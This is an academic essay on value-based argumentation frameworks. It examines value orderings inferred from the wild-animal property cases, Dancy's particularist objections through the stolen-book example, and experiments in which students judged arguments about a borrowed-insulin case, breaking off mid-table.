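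4. Use these preferences in the new case. A rule decides the case if its factors are present and no opposing rule defeats it.

Suppose a court decided for side *o* in a case with factors F, and the theory contains the rules F₁ → *o* and F₂ → not-*o*, where F₁ and F₂ are subsets of F. Then F₁ → *o* outranks F₂ → not-*o*, and val(F₁) outranks val(F₂), where val gives the set of values a rule promotes. Defeat works as it does in a VAF, so two conflicting rules with no ranking between them defeat each other, and the theory gives no answer.

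In this table, Pierson's only factor favours the defendant, so we can't infer a ranking from it. Any ranking has to be inferred from Keeble, which has two factors on one side and one on the other.

### Two readings of Keeble

Bench-Capon and Sartor treat Young's case as undecided and let each side build a theory. Young's side argues that Keeble won because he was earning his living, so productivity outranks reducing litigation. Young was also earning his living, so he should win too. This theory also explains why Post lost in Pierson, since he was hunting for sport.

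Hitchens can answer that Keeble won because he was earning his living on his own land. Keeble's case then shows only that productivity and property together outrank less litigation. It no longer helps Young, who was at sea, but it doesn't help Hitchens either, because it leaves open whether productivity alone outranks less litigation. To win, Hitchens has to add that less litigation outranks productivity, which no precedent supports. Bench-Capon and Sartor call such a preference *arbitrary*.

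The two readings allow different subsets of the six possible orderings of the three values. If a set of values ranks as high as its highest-ranked member, the livelihood reading leaves the three orderings that put productivity above less litigation. The reading that includes the land leaves four, all but the two that put less litigation first. Adding Hitchens's arbitrary preference to this second reading leaves only the ordering with property first, less litigation second and productivity third, which the livelihood reading excludes.

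Hitchens can do better by accepting the livelihood reading and pointing out that he was earning his living too. A decision for him then promotes both productivity and less litigation, while a decision for Young promotes only productivity. No precedent establishes that two values together outrank one of them alone, but if both are good, promoting both should be better. Bench-Capon and Sartor find this plausible but don't make it a general rule, because values can interfere with each other. They add that the judges in *Young* seem to have used this theory, going by Berman and Hafner's analysis. In *Argument Schemes for Reasoning with Legal Cases Using Values* (2013), Bench-Capon, Prakken and colleagues reach the same verdict with a later version of the method, which cancels any value that appears on both sides. This removes productivity, so the value of less litigation decides the case for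 Hitchens.

Bench-Capon and Sartor imagine a case that would separate the two readings of Keeble. It is exactly like Keeble's except that the hunter is on common land. The livelihood reading decides for him, while the reading that also counts land ownership gives no answer until someone adds a preference. If a court found for the hunter, there would be no reason to think that owning the land mattered, whereas a decision against him would justify including ownership as a factor.

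### The same decisions as graphs

The inferred ordering also depends on which arguments the modeller includes. In *Try To See It My Way*, Bench-Capon models the three cases as VAFs, and Pierson now yields a value ranking, which it did not in the table of factors. The court had authorities on both sides, with Justinian holding that pursuit was not enough to own an animal and Barbeyrac that bodily seizure was not necessary. Bench-Capon assigns the first argument the value of clarity and the second the value of encouraging useful and pleasurable activity. The majority ranked clarity higher, while a dissenting opinion ranked encouraging such activity higher.

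Bench-Capon reads Keeble as a case about land, which puts property above clarity, though he also draws a graph for the livelihood reading. In Young v Hitchens, he adds the argument that Hitchens competed unfairly. Young then wins whether clarity or economic activity ranks higher. To explain why Young lost, Bench-Capon adds a further argument, that the legislature, not the courts, should decide which competition is unfair. This argument promotes a new value, the proper role of the courts, which must outrank economic activity.

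From the three decisions, Bench-Capon derives a partial ordering of five values: the role of the courts first, then property and economic activity with no ranking between them, then clarity, then useful activity. Only two of the 120 complete orderings fit it. The decisions do not support an ordering this specific. Young was fishing in open water and the case involved no argument about property, so his defeat cannot show that the role of the courts outranks property. Bench-Capon also takes the preference for property over clarity from one reading of Keeble and the preference for economic activity over clarity from the other, although the court needed only one of them to find for Keeble.

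Hitchens may have won Young because he was trading too, or because the judges would not rule on unfair competition. Both explanations fit the outcome, but they attribute different rankings to the court. We could tell which is right only from the judges' written reasons, and Bench-Capon and Sartor say the same about whether a factor such as owning the land belongs in a theory.

### Fitting old cases and predicting new ones

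Young's theory explained both earlier decisions and relied on a preference taken from a precedent, but the court decided against him. Researchers who already knew that he had lost built the theories that get his case right. Since the method allows arbitrary preferences, a modeller can usually find a theory for either outcome, so agreement with past decisions is weak evidence for a theory. The earlier finding that most patterns of successful and failed attacks fit no ranking is less of a safeguard here, because it assumes a fixed set of arguments, and a legal theorist can add factors, arguments and values after reading the judgment. An ordering is better supported when it correctly decides cases that were not used to build it, and the same is true of an ordering inferred from a language model's choices.

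Bench-Capon (2001), in *Truth and Consequence*, claimed that considering social purposes gives precedents more predictive power. Chorley and Bench-Capon (2005), in *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction*, tested this claim. They wrote CATE (CAse Theory Editor), a program for building a theory by Bench-Capon and Sartor's steps and running it on cases. The cases came from US trade secrets law, which earlier researchers had analysed into 26 factors. Chorley and Bench-Capon grouped the factors under five values, such as keeping to confidentiality agreements and taking reasonable care of one's own secrets. They note that they are not legal experts and that others might have chosen differently.

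They split 32 cases into two groups. The first had 14, seven won by each side, and they left out some that an earlier researcher had flagged as problematic. They built each theory from at most four of these 14 and used the rest to check and refine it, mostly by reordering rules that the theory left tied. They then tested the theories on the second group of 18.

They built three theories. The "safe" theory contained only the narrowest rules that its four cases justified. The "simple" theory used as few factors as possible. For the "value driven" theory, they first decided how to rank the five values and then picked cases that supported this ranking. They ran each theory in eight versions, which differed in how the program compared factors and in whether it used only the chosen factors or all 26.

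| | Cases | Wrong or undecided after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Group used to build and refine | 14 | 0 or 1 |
| Group kept for testing | 18 | 3 to 8 |

So the theories fitted the first group almost perfectly and got between 10 and 15 of the 18 new cases right. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the plaintiff won 14 of the 18. A rule that always found for the plaintiff would have made four mistakes, and only four of the 24 versions made fewer. (Nothing in the evenly split first group would have suggested that rule.)

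Refinement often reduced errors on new cases too, in some versions of the safe theory from 11 to three. In another version, it removed the only error on the old cases but raised the errors on the new ones from three to six. This looks like overfitting, with the adjustment capturing something peculiar to the old cases.

The result most relevant to values came from adding the factors that a theory had left out, which the program ranked solely by the values they promote. Errors on the new cases fell by two in all four comparisons for the value-driven theory, but rose in all four for the simple theory and in three of the four for the safe theory. Chorley and Bench-Capon take the improvements as evidence that values explain how much weight factors carry. The evidence is modest, and it gives little support for inferring orderings from decisions, because the ordering that transferred best was the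 one the researchers had settled on before choosing their cases.

Chorley and Bench-Capon then let factors add up, with weights that followed the value ordering, so that several weak factors could outweigh a strong one. The best versions misclassified one of the 32 cases across both groups, so they made at most one error on the 18 test cases, which is clearly better than always backing the plaintiff. However, the researchers had already seen how the unweighted theories did on the test cases, and they tried many weighted versions, so those cases were no longer a fresh test.

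For the safe theory with all 26 factors, the remaining error was the Mineral Deposits case. Chorley and Bench-Capon thought the court had relied on a feature that none of the factors captured, and suggested that the case was unsuitable. They may well be right about the court's reasoning. But if researchers can set aside cases after a theory gets them wrong, the theory's score will improve whether or not it is any good. A fairer procedure would be to add the missing factor and test the theory on more cases.

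*AGATHA* (Chorley and Bench-Capon, 2004) describes a second program, which automatically generates theories to explain a body of case law, using a process modelled on how people argue from precedents. A program can try far more theories than a person can, and some will fit the old cases by luck, so it becomes more important to test the theories on cases that were not used to build them.

### Whose ordering a judgment shows

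A theory that predicts well may still describe only the values of a few judges. Atkinson and Bench-Capon defend inferring a value ordering from past judgments by arguing that, if judges are properly appointed, the majority's view should match what their society currently values. This is a claim about what courts ought to do, and a given court may fall short of it.

A majority of judges can agree on an outcome even when no majority agrees on a ranking of values. Suppose three judges hear Keeble's case and accept both arguments for him, one based on his land and the other on his trade.

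| Judge | Ranking | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First | property, clarity, trade | Keeble wins because of his land |
| Second | trade, clarity, property | Keeble wins because of his trade |
| Third | clarity, property, trade | Keeble loses |

Keeble wins by two votes to one, but the second and third judges rank clarity above property, and the first and third rank clarity above trade. Whichever reading of Keeble we adopt, we attribute to the court a preference that most of its members reject. The two judges in the majority agree only that at least one of property and trade outranks clarity. Lisowski and colleagues found this problem in group decisions, and it is a reason to infer only the weakest preference that explains a judgment, unless the written opinions justify a stronger one.

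Judges who think alike avoid this difficulty, and Bench-Capon gives a reason to expect that they often do. Lawyers absorb the values of a legal system during their training, and he suggests that judgments seldom mention values because everyone involved takes them for granted. But this explains agreement only among lawyers, since the rest of society has not had the training. Bench-Capon also names social attitudes and political ideology as sources of judges' rankings. As an example of ideology, he cites a 1980s ruling in which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that an attempt to subsidise public transport in London was illegal. He attributes the controversial reading of the statute to the prevalence of right-wing thinking at the time. If he is right, an analyst who took the ruling as evidence of what British society valued would have captured only one side of a political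 argument.

This may not matter much to a lawyer arguing a case. Bench-Capon and Sartor point out that someone who rejects the community's current ranking is trying to change it, and so is arguing from politics and morality rather than precedent. A court can follow a ranking because it is established, whether or not most people share it.

### When courts change their minds

Established rankings also change. In *Furman v. Georgia*, the US Supreme Court's 1972 death penalty case, Justice Marshall wrote that precedent gives way to changing values. Bench-Capon notes that the role of women has changed greatly since 1945, and that courts came to decide differently about who may stay in the marital home after domestic violence, although the legislation had not changed. He expects judges to lag behind social change, partly because new judges join a court one at a time. The wild animal cases span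 137 years and two countries, so it is a substantial assumption that all three reflect a single ordering.

If an early decision puts property above clarity and a later one puts clarity above property, a theory that includes both is inconsistent, which Bench-Capon and Sartor's criteria rule out. The analyst can follow their suggestion and give more weight to recent decisions and higher courts, or she can treat the court before and after the change as two audiences. Both are reasonable when the court has changed its mind. But if she may announce a change whenever a prediction fails, no decision can count against her theory. She needs evidence of the change apart from the decision she failed to predict, such as an opinion that states the new ranking or later cases that the new ordering correctly predicts.

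A surprising verdict may also leave the value ordering unchanged. Suppose a court finds for a hunter who had mortally wounded a fox before someone else carried it off. If a model's only relevant factor is that the hunter had not caught the animal, this decision looks like a reversal of Pierson. But the judgment in Pierson itself refers to animals "caught or mortally wounded". Bench-Capon and Sartor therefore also describe control over an animal as a scale, running from no contact through seeing, starting and wounding it to capture. The two decisions are consistent on that scale, and the modeller was wrong to draw the line at capture.

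## The borrowed book that was stolen: moral particularism against fixed orderings

The theories that researchers built from the wild animal cases assume that a feature always favours the same side. Earning a living, for example, always counts in favour of the party who does it. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that reasons work this way. One of his examples, from *Moral Reasons* (1993), is a borrowed book. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a Harvard University seminar handout on his work, summarises it. If you lend me a book, that is usually a reason for me to return it. But if it turns out that you had stolen it from a library, the loan gives me "no reason at all" to do so.

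Dancy means that the loan gives the borrower no reason to return the book to the thief, not that a stronger reason outweighs it. Someone who breaks a promise to visit a friend in order to take an injured stranger to hospital still had a reason to visit, and probably owes the friend an apology. The borrower who takes the stolen book back to the library owes the thief nothing on account of the loan.

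### From holism to particularism

In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy defends *holism* about reasons, the view that a feature which counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against the action. The opposing view, *atomism*, is that a reason counts the same way wherever it occurs.

Dancy's other examples include a promise made under duress, which he thinks gives no reason to keep it, and a boy called Little Joe who squishes worms for fun. That an action would bring someone pleasure is often a reason for it, but Dancy thinks Joe's pleasure is a reason against what he does. He calls a fact that stops another fact from being a reason a *disabler*, and a fact that allows another to be a reason an *enabler*. Other facts only change a reason's strength. If a woman needs help, the fact that nobody else is around may strengthen my reason to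 help her, which Dancy calls *intensifying* it.

Particularism adds to holism the claim that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles. Holism makes this claim tempting because, if any feature can lose or reverse its force, then "return what you borrow to the person who lent it" will have exceptions, and a longer principle that lists them may have exceptions of its own. Another motive is historical. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, philosophers have long searched for principles that codify morality, and none has won wide agreement.

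Holism does not entail particularism, however, because the exceptions might themselves follow rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives Kant as a possible example. On one reading, making someone happy counts in an action's favour when the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and counts for nothing otherwise. Whether happiness counts then depends on context, as holists claim, but a principle determines when it does. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good just is being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that malicious pleasures don't count.

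Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, describes an intermediate position, a weak particularism on which some considerations count for an action in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, argues that a plausible particularism based on Dancy's holism would be close to generalism. He finds it hard to believe, for instance, that causing suffering to an animal could ever fail to count against an action.

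### Changing weight and changing direction

Dancy's examples raise two problems for a VAF. The first is that the weight of a value may vary from case to case. Suppose Ruth has promised to meet a friend at six and passes a stranger whose car has broken down. She should keep her appointment if the street is busy, but stop if the road is empty. If keeping the promise serves fidelity and stopping serves helping others, no single ordering of these values gives both verdicts. A defender of VAFs can deal with this problem by letting the ordering depend on the case.

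The other problem is that a consideration that favours an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or count against it. Using a new ordering for each case is not enough to solve this. Suppose Ruth has borrowed two books from Ben, a novel that he owns and an atlas that he stole from a library. The library has since closed, and nobody else has a claim to the atlas. Ruth would enjoy keeping both books. If Dancy is right, she should return the novel but has no reason against keeping the atlas.

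| Argument | Value | Verdict if Dancy is right |
|---|---|---|
| Return the novel to Ben, who lent it | fidelity | accept |
| Keep the novel | enjoyment | reject |
| Return the atlas to Ben, who lent it | fidelity | reject |
| Keep the atlas | enjoyment | accept |

The two arguments about each book attack each other. For the novel, Ruth has to rank fidelity above enjoyment, and for the atlas she has to rank enjoyment above fidelity. No single ordering does both, and since the books belong to one case, she cannot switch orderings between them. In a VAF, attacks from fidelity on enjoyment either all succeed or all fail. This constraint is usually useful, but it gives the wrong result here.

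The modeller can repair the graph by adding a fifth argument, that Ben stole the atlas and so borrowing it created no duty to him. This argument attacks the one for returning the atlas. If it promotes property, its attack fails for anyone who ranks fidelity above property, and Ruth has to return the atlas to the thief if she also ranks fidelity above enjoyment. This treats the theft as a competing consideration, and Dancy denies that it is one. If the new argument promotes fidelity, because it concerns what the loan requires of her, its attack succeeds under every ordering. The argument for returning the atlas is then indefensible, and Ruth can keep the atlas and still return the novel.

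The modeller could also give the new argument the value of fact, which every audience ranks first. But although the theft is a fact, the claim that theft cancels a borrower's duty is a moral one, and anyone who disputed that claim would appear to be denying a fact.

So a VAF can represent the atlas case correctly, but only because the modeller has already decided that the theft cancels the duty. She could equally leave the argument for returning the atlas out of the graph. The ordering of values contributes nothing to the result in either version.

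When a consideration switches between supporting and opposing an action, the modeller must add both an attack and an argument. For Little Joe, the modeller adds an attack on the argument "let him, because he enjoys it" and adds the argument "stop him, because he enjoys it", which might promote kindness. Dung's arguments have no internal parts, so the graph does not show that both rest on the same fact.

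### Arguing about preferences

Modgil's 2009 theory lets arguments attack attacks, so people can give reasons for a preference. Dung's framework consists of a set of arguments and the attacks between them. Modgil adds a relation D, which pairs an argument C with an attack of A on B. If C is accepted, A's attack on B fails. If C attacks A's attack on B and C′ attacks B's attack on A, then C and C′ express opposite preferences, so they must attack each other.

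Modgil and Bench-Capon illustrate this with a weather forecast in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*. One person says London will be dry because the BBC forecast sunshine, and another says it will be wet because CNN forecast rain. The first adds that the BBC is more trustworthy, which protects his argument from hers. She replies that statistics show CNN to be more accurate, which protects her argument from his. The claims about trustworthiness and accuracy attack each other. She then argues that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct, which disables his claim's attack on hers, so the discussion ends in favour of rain.

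This handles the two books better than a VAF does, because D applies to single attacks. The argument "Ben stole the atlas, so the loan matters less than Ruth's enjoyment" can disable just the attack of returning the atlas on keeping it, so fidelity still wins for the novel. Modgil and Bench-Capon use more general preference arguments when they translate a VAF into the extended framework. "Enjoyment over fidelity" disables every attack by a fidelity argument on an enjoyment argument, so the original difficulty returns unless the modeller adds arguments about particular pairs, which Modgil and Bench-Capon allow.

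Even then, the loan is still a reason to return the atlas, though an outranked one. Suppose Ruth does not want to keep the atlas. Nothing then attacks the argument for returning it, so every audience accepts that she should take it back to the thief. But if the theft cancels the loan, she may do as she likes with the atlas. An argument about preferences can explain why one reason beats another, but to show that something is no reason at all, we still need to attack the argument that relies on it.

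The extended framework answers the problem of changing weight more completely, because it lets people argue for an ordering. Modgil and Bench-Capon arrange a dispute in three levels: the original arguments, the preferences between values, and the audiences. Each audience disables the attacks on the preferences it holds. They then translate this structure into an ordinary Dung framework by adding two arguments for each attack of A on B, "A is not acceptable" and "A defeats B". A attacks "A is not acceptable", which attacks "A defeats B", which attacks B. A preference can then attack "A defeats B" as an ordinary argument.

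In the resulting framework, an argument belongs to every preferred extension exactly when it is objectively acceptable in the VAF. With *n* values, the framework needs only *n*(*n* − 1) preference arguments, but it also needs *n*! audience arguments, which is unmanageable for more than a few values.

They also use the translation to improve the persuasion game. In a ring of three arguments, two promoting property and one promoting life, the life argument is acceptable under both orderings, but in earlier versions of the game its defender had to declare a ranking to save it. In the new version he can say that life outranks property, withdraw the claim when his opponent replies that property outranks life, and then answer her objection with the other property argument. She could block that argument only with the life argument's attack on it, which fails under the ranking she has just committed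 herself to, so he wins without being committed to a ranking.

### Arguing about which value an action promotes

In a VAF, the modeller decides which value each argument promotes, and the participants cannot dispute that choice. Verheij (2013), in *Arguments About Values*, proposes a way for them to dispute it using DefLog, a logical language with a conditional for support and a negation for attack. Conditionals can contain other conditionals, so a speaker can support or attack the connection between two claims as well as the claims themselves. For example, a witness's statement that Peter shot George supports the claim that he did. The statement that the witness is untrustworthy attacks the step from the testimony to that claim, but does not show that Peter is innocent.

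An attack on the connection between an action and a value is very close to Dancy's idea of a disabler. Let *r* stand for returning the atlas to Ben and *f* for keeping faith with the lender. The usual connection is *r* → *f*. If *s* is the theft and × marks an attack, then *s* → ×(*r* → *f*) means that the theft breaks this connection. An enabler has the form *t* → (*r* → *f*), where *t* might be Ben's ownership of the book. Ruth can then accept that she borrowed the atlas and that keeping faith with lenders matters, but deny that returning the atlas has anything to do with keeping faith.

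Verheij's own example is the Dutch debate about letting homeowners deduct mortgage interest from their taxes. A supporter of free markets could say that the deduction inflates house prices and so damages a free housing market. The VVD, a liberal party that might be expected to agree, fiercely opposed abolishing the deduction, apparently because it softens high tax rates for people with high incomes. In Verheij's model, the VVD's preference for low taxes attacks the claim that the deduction damages the market. But a person can prefer low taxes and admit the damage, so here the model fails to separate whether a value is affected from how much it matters. Attacking the claim with evidence about house prices would keep the two separate.

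Once an argument can lose its value, the rule for defeats must handle arguments without one. It must also handle arguments with several, since policies often affect more than one value and people in experiments assign several values to a single argument. Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, allow both. They point out that Bench-Capon's rule then no longer works, because it compares one value per argument. If B promotes both red and blue and A promotes only red, it is unclear whether B should rank higher for promoting both.

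They reinterpret a preference between values as a statement about groups of arguments. In a VAF, ranking human rights above good world relations means that every argument from human rights outranks every argument from world relations. A person might mean only that the best argument from human rights outranks every argument from world relations. An algorithm then ranks the arguments in a way that satisfies the stated preferences. The "optimistic" version places each argument as high as the preferences allow, and the "pessimistic" version places each as low as possible.

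This gives an odd result for the two books. Suppose the theft has removed the value from the argument for returning the atlas, and Ruth ranks fidelity above enjoyment. None of her preferences places anything above the argument without a value, so the optimistic version puts it at the top, and she has to return the atlas to the thief. The pessimistic version puts it level with the arguments for keeping the books, so the atlas arguments defeat each other and she gets no answer. Neither version treats an argument without a value as having no force. The modeller can place it at the bottom by inventing a value that only this argument promotes and ranking enjoyment above that value, but then the modeller has entered the exception by hand.

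Another extension lets arguments promote values to different degrees. Bench-Capon and colleagues took this idea, in their 2013 paper, from CATO, an earlier legal reasoning program that marked some factors as weaker than others. An opponent can object that a factor promotes its value only weakly, and the other side can answer by citing another factor that promotes the same value. They also consider different ways of comparing groups of values, such as by their strongest member or by counting. If two lesser values together always matter more than one greater value, the side with more values wins and the ordering of values only breaks ties.

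Degrees work well for Ruth's example of the broken-down stranger, because stopping helps a great deal on an empty road and hardly at all on a busy street. The weight of a reason can then vary while the ordering of values stays fixed. But if the only degrees are "ordinary" and "weak", a reason can't lose all its weight, or favour an action in one case and count against it in another.

### When the situation determines what an action promotes

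Atkinson and Bench-Capon use transition systems, which are diagrams of possible situations with arrows for the actions that lead from one to another. Each arrow is labelled + for a value the transition promotes, − for a value it works against and = for a value it doesn't affect. Because the labels belong to transitions, the same action can promote a value in one situation and set it back in another.

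Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example is an old puzzle about a farmer who has to cross a river with a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds. His boat holds only one of them at a time, and if he leaves them alone together, the dog will eat the chicken or the chicken will eat the seeds. They assume that he cares most about keeping his possessions, then about making progress, then about not rowing anything back, and finally about the dog's company. He starts by taking the chicken across, which promotes progress, and rowing it straight back would undo that. Two crossings later he does row the chicken back, because every alternative is worse, and on the last crossing he takes it over again. The value of rowing the chicken changes several times while his ordering stays the same.

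The two books fit the same pattern. Giving Ben a book gets + for fidelity if the book is his and = if he stole it. If the library is still open, giving him its atlas also gets − for property. Ruth can rank fidelity above enjoyment in both cases and still keep the atlas, because fidelity gives her no argument for returning it to him.

This is the strongest formal reply to the stolen book, but it relies on an assumption that every VAF makes. However much the facts about an action vary, promoting a value must always count in the action's favour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some particularists accept that an action's being just is always a reason to do it, while Dancy rejects even principles of that kind. VAFs are compatible with the more moderate view.

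Little Joe is the harder case, because pleasure is a plausible value and Dancy thinks Joe's pleasure in squishing worms counts against doing it. A modeller can say that the relevant value is innocent pleasure, or that cruelty is a separate value. A utilitarian can instead deny Dancy's verdict and say that Joe's pleasure slightly improves a bad action, and that we resist this because we confuse judging what Joe does with judging what sort of boy he is.

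John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) responds directly to Dancy with a logic of default rules, which hold unless something interferes. A rule such as "if you borrowed it from someone, return it to them" is triggered when its condition is true, and the condition is then a reason to return it. Rules can have priorities, so one triggered rule can override another. A rule can also exclude another from consideration. If "the lender stole it" excludes the rule about borrowing, the loan is no longer a reason at all, rather than a reason that is outweighed.

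A further rule can remove that exclusion. If Ben has since paid the library for the atlas, Ruth may owe it to him after all. In this system, whether a consideration counts as a reason depends on the context, as holists say, but general rules determine when it does. Horty therefore concludes that holism does not establish particularism. Unlike the transition system, his logic includes the rules that explain why the theft matters, and a critic can examine them.

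### Whether the exceptions ever run out

Dancy can reply that these repairs handle only the exceptions someone has already thought of. The modeller has to know that theft cancels a loan before she can draw the attack, break the connection, label the transition or write the rule. If the possible exceptions are endless, or follow no pattern, no finite set of rules will cover them all.

Philosophers have had the same dispute without the formal machinery. An atomist can say that Dancy described the reason incompletely, and that the full reason was always "I borrowed from you a book that you rightfully own". Ruth has that reason to return the novel but never had it to return the atlas. Dancy objects that once we start including such conditions we will have to keep adding them, until the reason contains nearly everything about the situation and is useless for deciding anything. The Harvard University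 handout replies that it is difficult to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of his cases. Dancy can still say that nothing guarantees the list will end, but this weaker claim allows that some reasons never vary and denies only that they have to be invariant.

I think how VAFs handle exceptions matters more than how many exceptions there are, and their approach has more in common with particularism than their fixed orderings suggest.

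An argument in a VAF stands until somebody attacks it, and nobody has to list the possible attacks in advance. The philosopher Richard Holton proposes a similar reading of moral principles, on which "lying is wrong" means that if an action is a lie, *and that's it*, then it is wrong. The phrase "that's it" rules out any principle that overrides this one. Mark Lance and Margaret Little suggest that such principles hold under normal conditions, so deceiving other players need not be wrong in a game where deception is part of the fun.

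A particularist can therefore accept a VAF as a record of one dispute, since the people in it have raised only finitely many objections. But she will object when someone applies its ordering to the next dispute, as the researchers did with the wild animal cases.

She cannot accept everything about the record, though. Dancy's picture has three levels: the plain facts about an action, the reasons those facts provide, and whether the action is right overall. A VAF starts from the second level, so it does not matter to the model how irregular the step from facts to reasons is. But EXTEND gets from reasons to a verdict by a fixed rule, and Dancy holds that no finite rule can do this. Selim Berker argued in 2007 that this denial leaves particularists without a coherent idea of a reason. To call something a reason is to say that it counts in favour of an action, and Berker thinks this is hard to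 understand if we cannot describe how reasons combine into a verdict. If he is right, particularists need some rule for combining reasons, although it need not be Bench-Capon's.

### An ordering that can change every time

Bench-Capon has himself moved away from fixed orderings. In a short 2021 paper, *Audiences and Argument Strength*, he argues that describing an audience only by its values oversimplifies, because people also differ over which authorities they trust and how they feel about risk and loss. A risk-averse person may prefer the certainty of promoting a lesser value to the chance of promoting a greater one, and a loss-averse person may care more about avoiding damage to a lesser value than about promoting a greater one.

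He adds that these aspects have no fixed order of importance. In *Furman v. Georgia*, Justice Marshall let changing values override precedent, while Chief Justice Burger thought the court should follow an earlier decision whatever the current values were. The same person may also choose differently on different days, because "sometimes one feels lucky". Bench-Capon concludes that an argument's strength is not a lasting property and that we have to determine it afresh in each conflict. He suggests that a framework in which arguments can attack attacks may be the best way to represent this.

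This allows the weight of a value to vary, but it falls short of holism. Dancy thinks that features of the situation, such as the theft, determine what is a reason, and that a person can get this wrong. For Bench-Capon, the variation comes largely from the audience's temperament and mood, and the choice reveals which argument the person found stronger. Feeling lucky may explain why Ruth took a gamble, but it is no reason to think she ought to have.

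His view also raises the opposite worry to Dancy's. If a choice reveals how strong the arguments are, and their strength may differ next time, then no series of choices can conflict with an ordering, so the ordering neither predicts nor justifies anything. Modgil's framework has the same weakness if preferences are unconstrained. A value ordering could reproduce few of Sadowski and Chudziak's random patterns for five arguments, but a modeller who can add a separate preference argument for each attack can reproduce almost any pattern. Her only limit is that when two arguments attack each other, she can't make both attacks fail.

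Some recent models have no ordering of values. In *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* (Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, 2024), each agent sets a minimum for each value and gives each proposition a weight for each value. If any of a proposition's weights falls below the minimum for that value, the agent refuses to argue from the proposition and adopts its negation. Ruth could refuse to accept that she should return the atlas, because that proposition scores too low on respect for property, and still accept that she should return the novel. But the model does not connect the weights of different propositions, so she could just as easily do the reverse. Wallner and colleagues contrast their model with one by Yu, Ju and Chen, which has a separate value ordering for each "context". Those contexts represent the parties to a discussion, so orderings can differ between people, but this does not address Dancy's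 point about situations.

An ordering of values can change with the case and still constrain people if they have to explain each change. Particularists and generalists mostly agree that two cases can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. This alone requires very little, because any two cases differ in some way, even if only in when they occur. Dancy, however, also thinks that some features have a default direction. Pain, on his view, is bad by default, so only cases where it isn't bad need explaining. Someone who departs from her usual ordering would then have to explain why, and others could attack her explanation like any other argument.

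Suppose Ruth keeps the atlas because Ben stole it, and a month later returns a borrowed bicycle to a man she knows stole it. She may have a good reason for treating the two cases differently, such as that the man has since paid the owner. If her only reason is that it was a Tuesday, we can object that the day has nothing to do with what she owes him. We can make this criticism without a complete list of exceptions to the rule that we should return what we borrow.

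## The Martina experiments: how people judge value-based arguments

Hal, Katie, Ruth and their rankings of values are invented. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* (Bodanza and Freidin, 2023) uses a version of the insulin case to test whether real people judge arguments as a VAF does. It reports four experiments in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, each with 56 to 74 undergraduates. The students had no background in logic or argumentation theory and received no instructions on how to evaluate an argument.

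### The insulin case

In the first experiment, 64 students read about Martina, who loses her insulin by accident and uses some that belongs to Carla, an acquaintance who is out. The researchers replaced Hal with a woman to avoid a possible gender bias. The students then read four arguments close to those in Christie's version of the case. A is that Martina can use the insulin because her life depends on it, and B is that she can't because this infringes Carla's property rights. C is that she can if she replaces it afterwards, and D is that she need not replace it, because she could take it to save her life even if she were too poor to pay.

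The students said which value each argument promoted and which value mattered more in the story. They marked which pairs of arguments were incompatible and which arguments defeated which others when considered on their own. Finally, they chose the winning arguments. The second experiment, with 62 students, used the same story but asked them to rate the importance of each value separately from 1 to 10. It also invited them to add any important argument that was missing.

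| Argument | Value in Bench-Capon's graph | Students who gave that value alone (first / second experiment) | Students who chose it as a winner (first / second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: her life depends on it | life | 72% / 92% | 59% / 52% |
| B: it infringes Carla's property | property | 94% / 94% | 25% / 13% |
| C: she can if she replaces it | property | 1.6% / 21% | 67% / 59% |
| D: she need not replace it | life | 11% / 69% | 1% / 4% |

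(The paper's own table has 16 percent for C in the first experiment. The text mentions only one student, and the other answers leave no room for more, so this looks like a misprint for 1.6.)

Nothing attacks D in Bench-Capon's graph, so every audience accepts it, even one that has not ranked the values, but almost no student did. The story never mentions that Martina is poor, and Bodanza and Freidin suggest that students took D to concern an exceptional case that didn't apply to her. In the second experiment, 19 students (31 percent) added arguments or comments, and 11 of them objected to D or argued that Martina must replace the insulin. One pointed out that Martina must have had the money for insulin, since she had insulin to lose. Another wrote that Carla's life would also be in danger if Carla ran out.

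That last comment may also explain why so many students tied C to life. Bodanza and Freidin suggest that they did so because C defends A, but replacing the insulin also protects Carla. In Bench-Capon's six-argument graph, C answers the objection that Hal is endangering her.

In the first experiment, the most common answer, given by 31 percent of students, was to choose A and C together. Of these students, 60 percent put life first and 40 percent ranked life and property equally. On Bench-Capon's graph, the first group should accept {A, B, D} and the second {B, D}. A VAF can produce the students' answer if C promotes life and another life-promoting argument, about the danger to Carla, defeats D. C is then undefeated and defeats B under either ranking, so both groups should accept A and C. These changes were made after seeing the answers, which is usually suspect, but the students themselves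 supplied the label and the extra argument.

The students' rankings cannot account for most of their disagreement. After {A, C}, the most popular choices were C alone (23 percent) and A alone (11 percent), and nobody in these three groups put property first. Everyone who chose A alone put life first, as did 60 percent of those who chose A and C and 22 percent of those who chose C alone. If the students who put life first reasoned in the way a VAF describes, they must have had different graphs or labels in mind. The labels certainly differed, since only three of the 64 students gave every argument exactly one value.

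### What the prediction rates mean

Bodanza and Freidin built a separate framework for each student from the defeats, labels and preferences that the student reported, then checked its predictions against the student's choice of winners. The success rates count single judgments rather than whole positions. In the first experiment, 64 students judged four arguments each, so a rate of 71.9 percent means that the model predicted 184 of the 256 judgments correctly. At a rate of about 70 percent, the model gets more than one of a student's four arguments wrong on average, compared with two for a coin toss.

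They compared the VAF with several simpler and more complex models. The plain attack graph treats every reported defeat as an attack and ignores values. The values-only model ignores attacks and defeats and predicts that a student accepts the arguments promoting the value she prefers. The last row of the table, which is not in their paper, shows the approximate score from predicting the same answer for every student.

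| Prediction | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAF | 69.6% | 69.4% | 49.1% |
| Plain attack graph | 66.4% | 68.5% | 44.6% |
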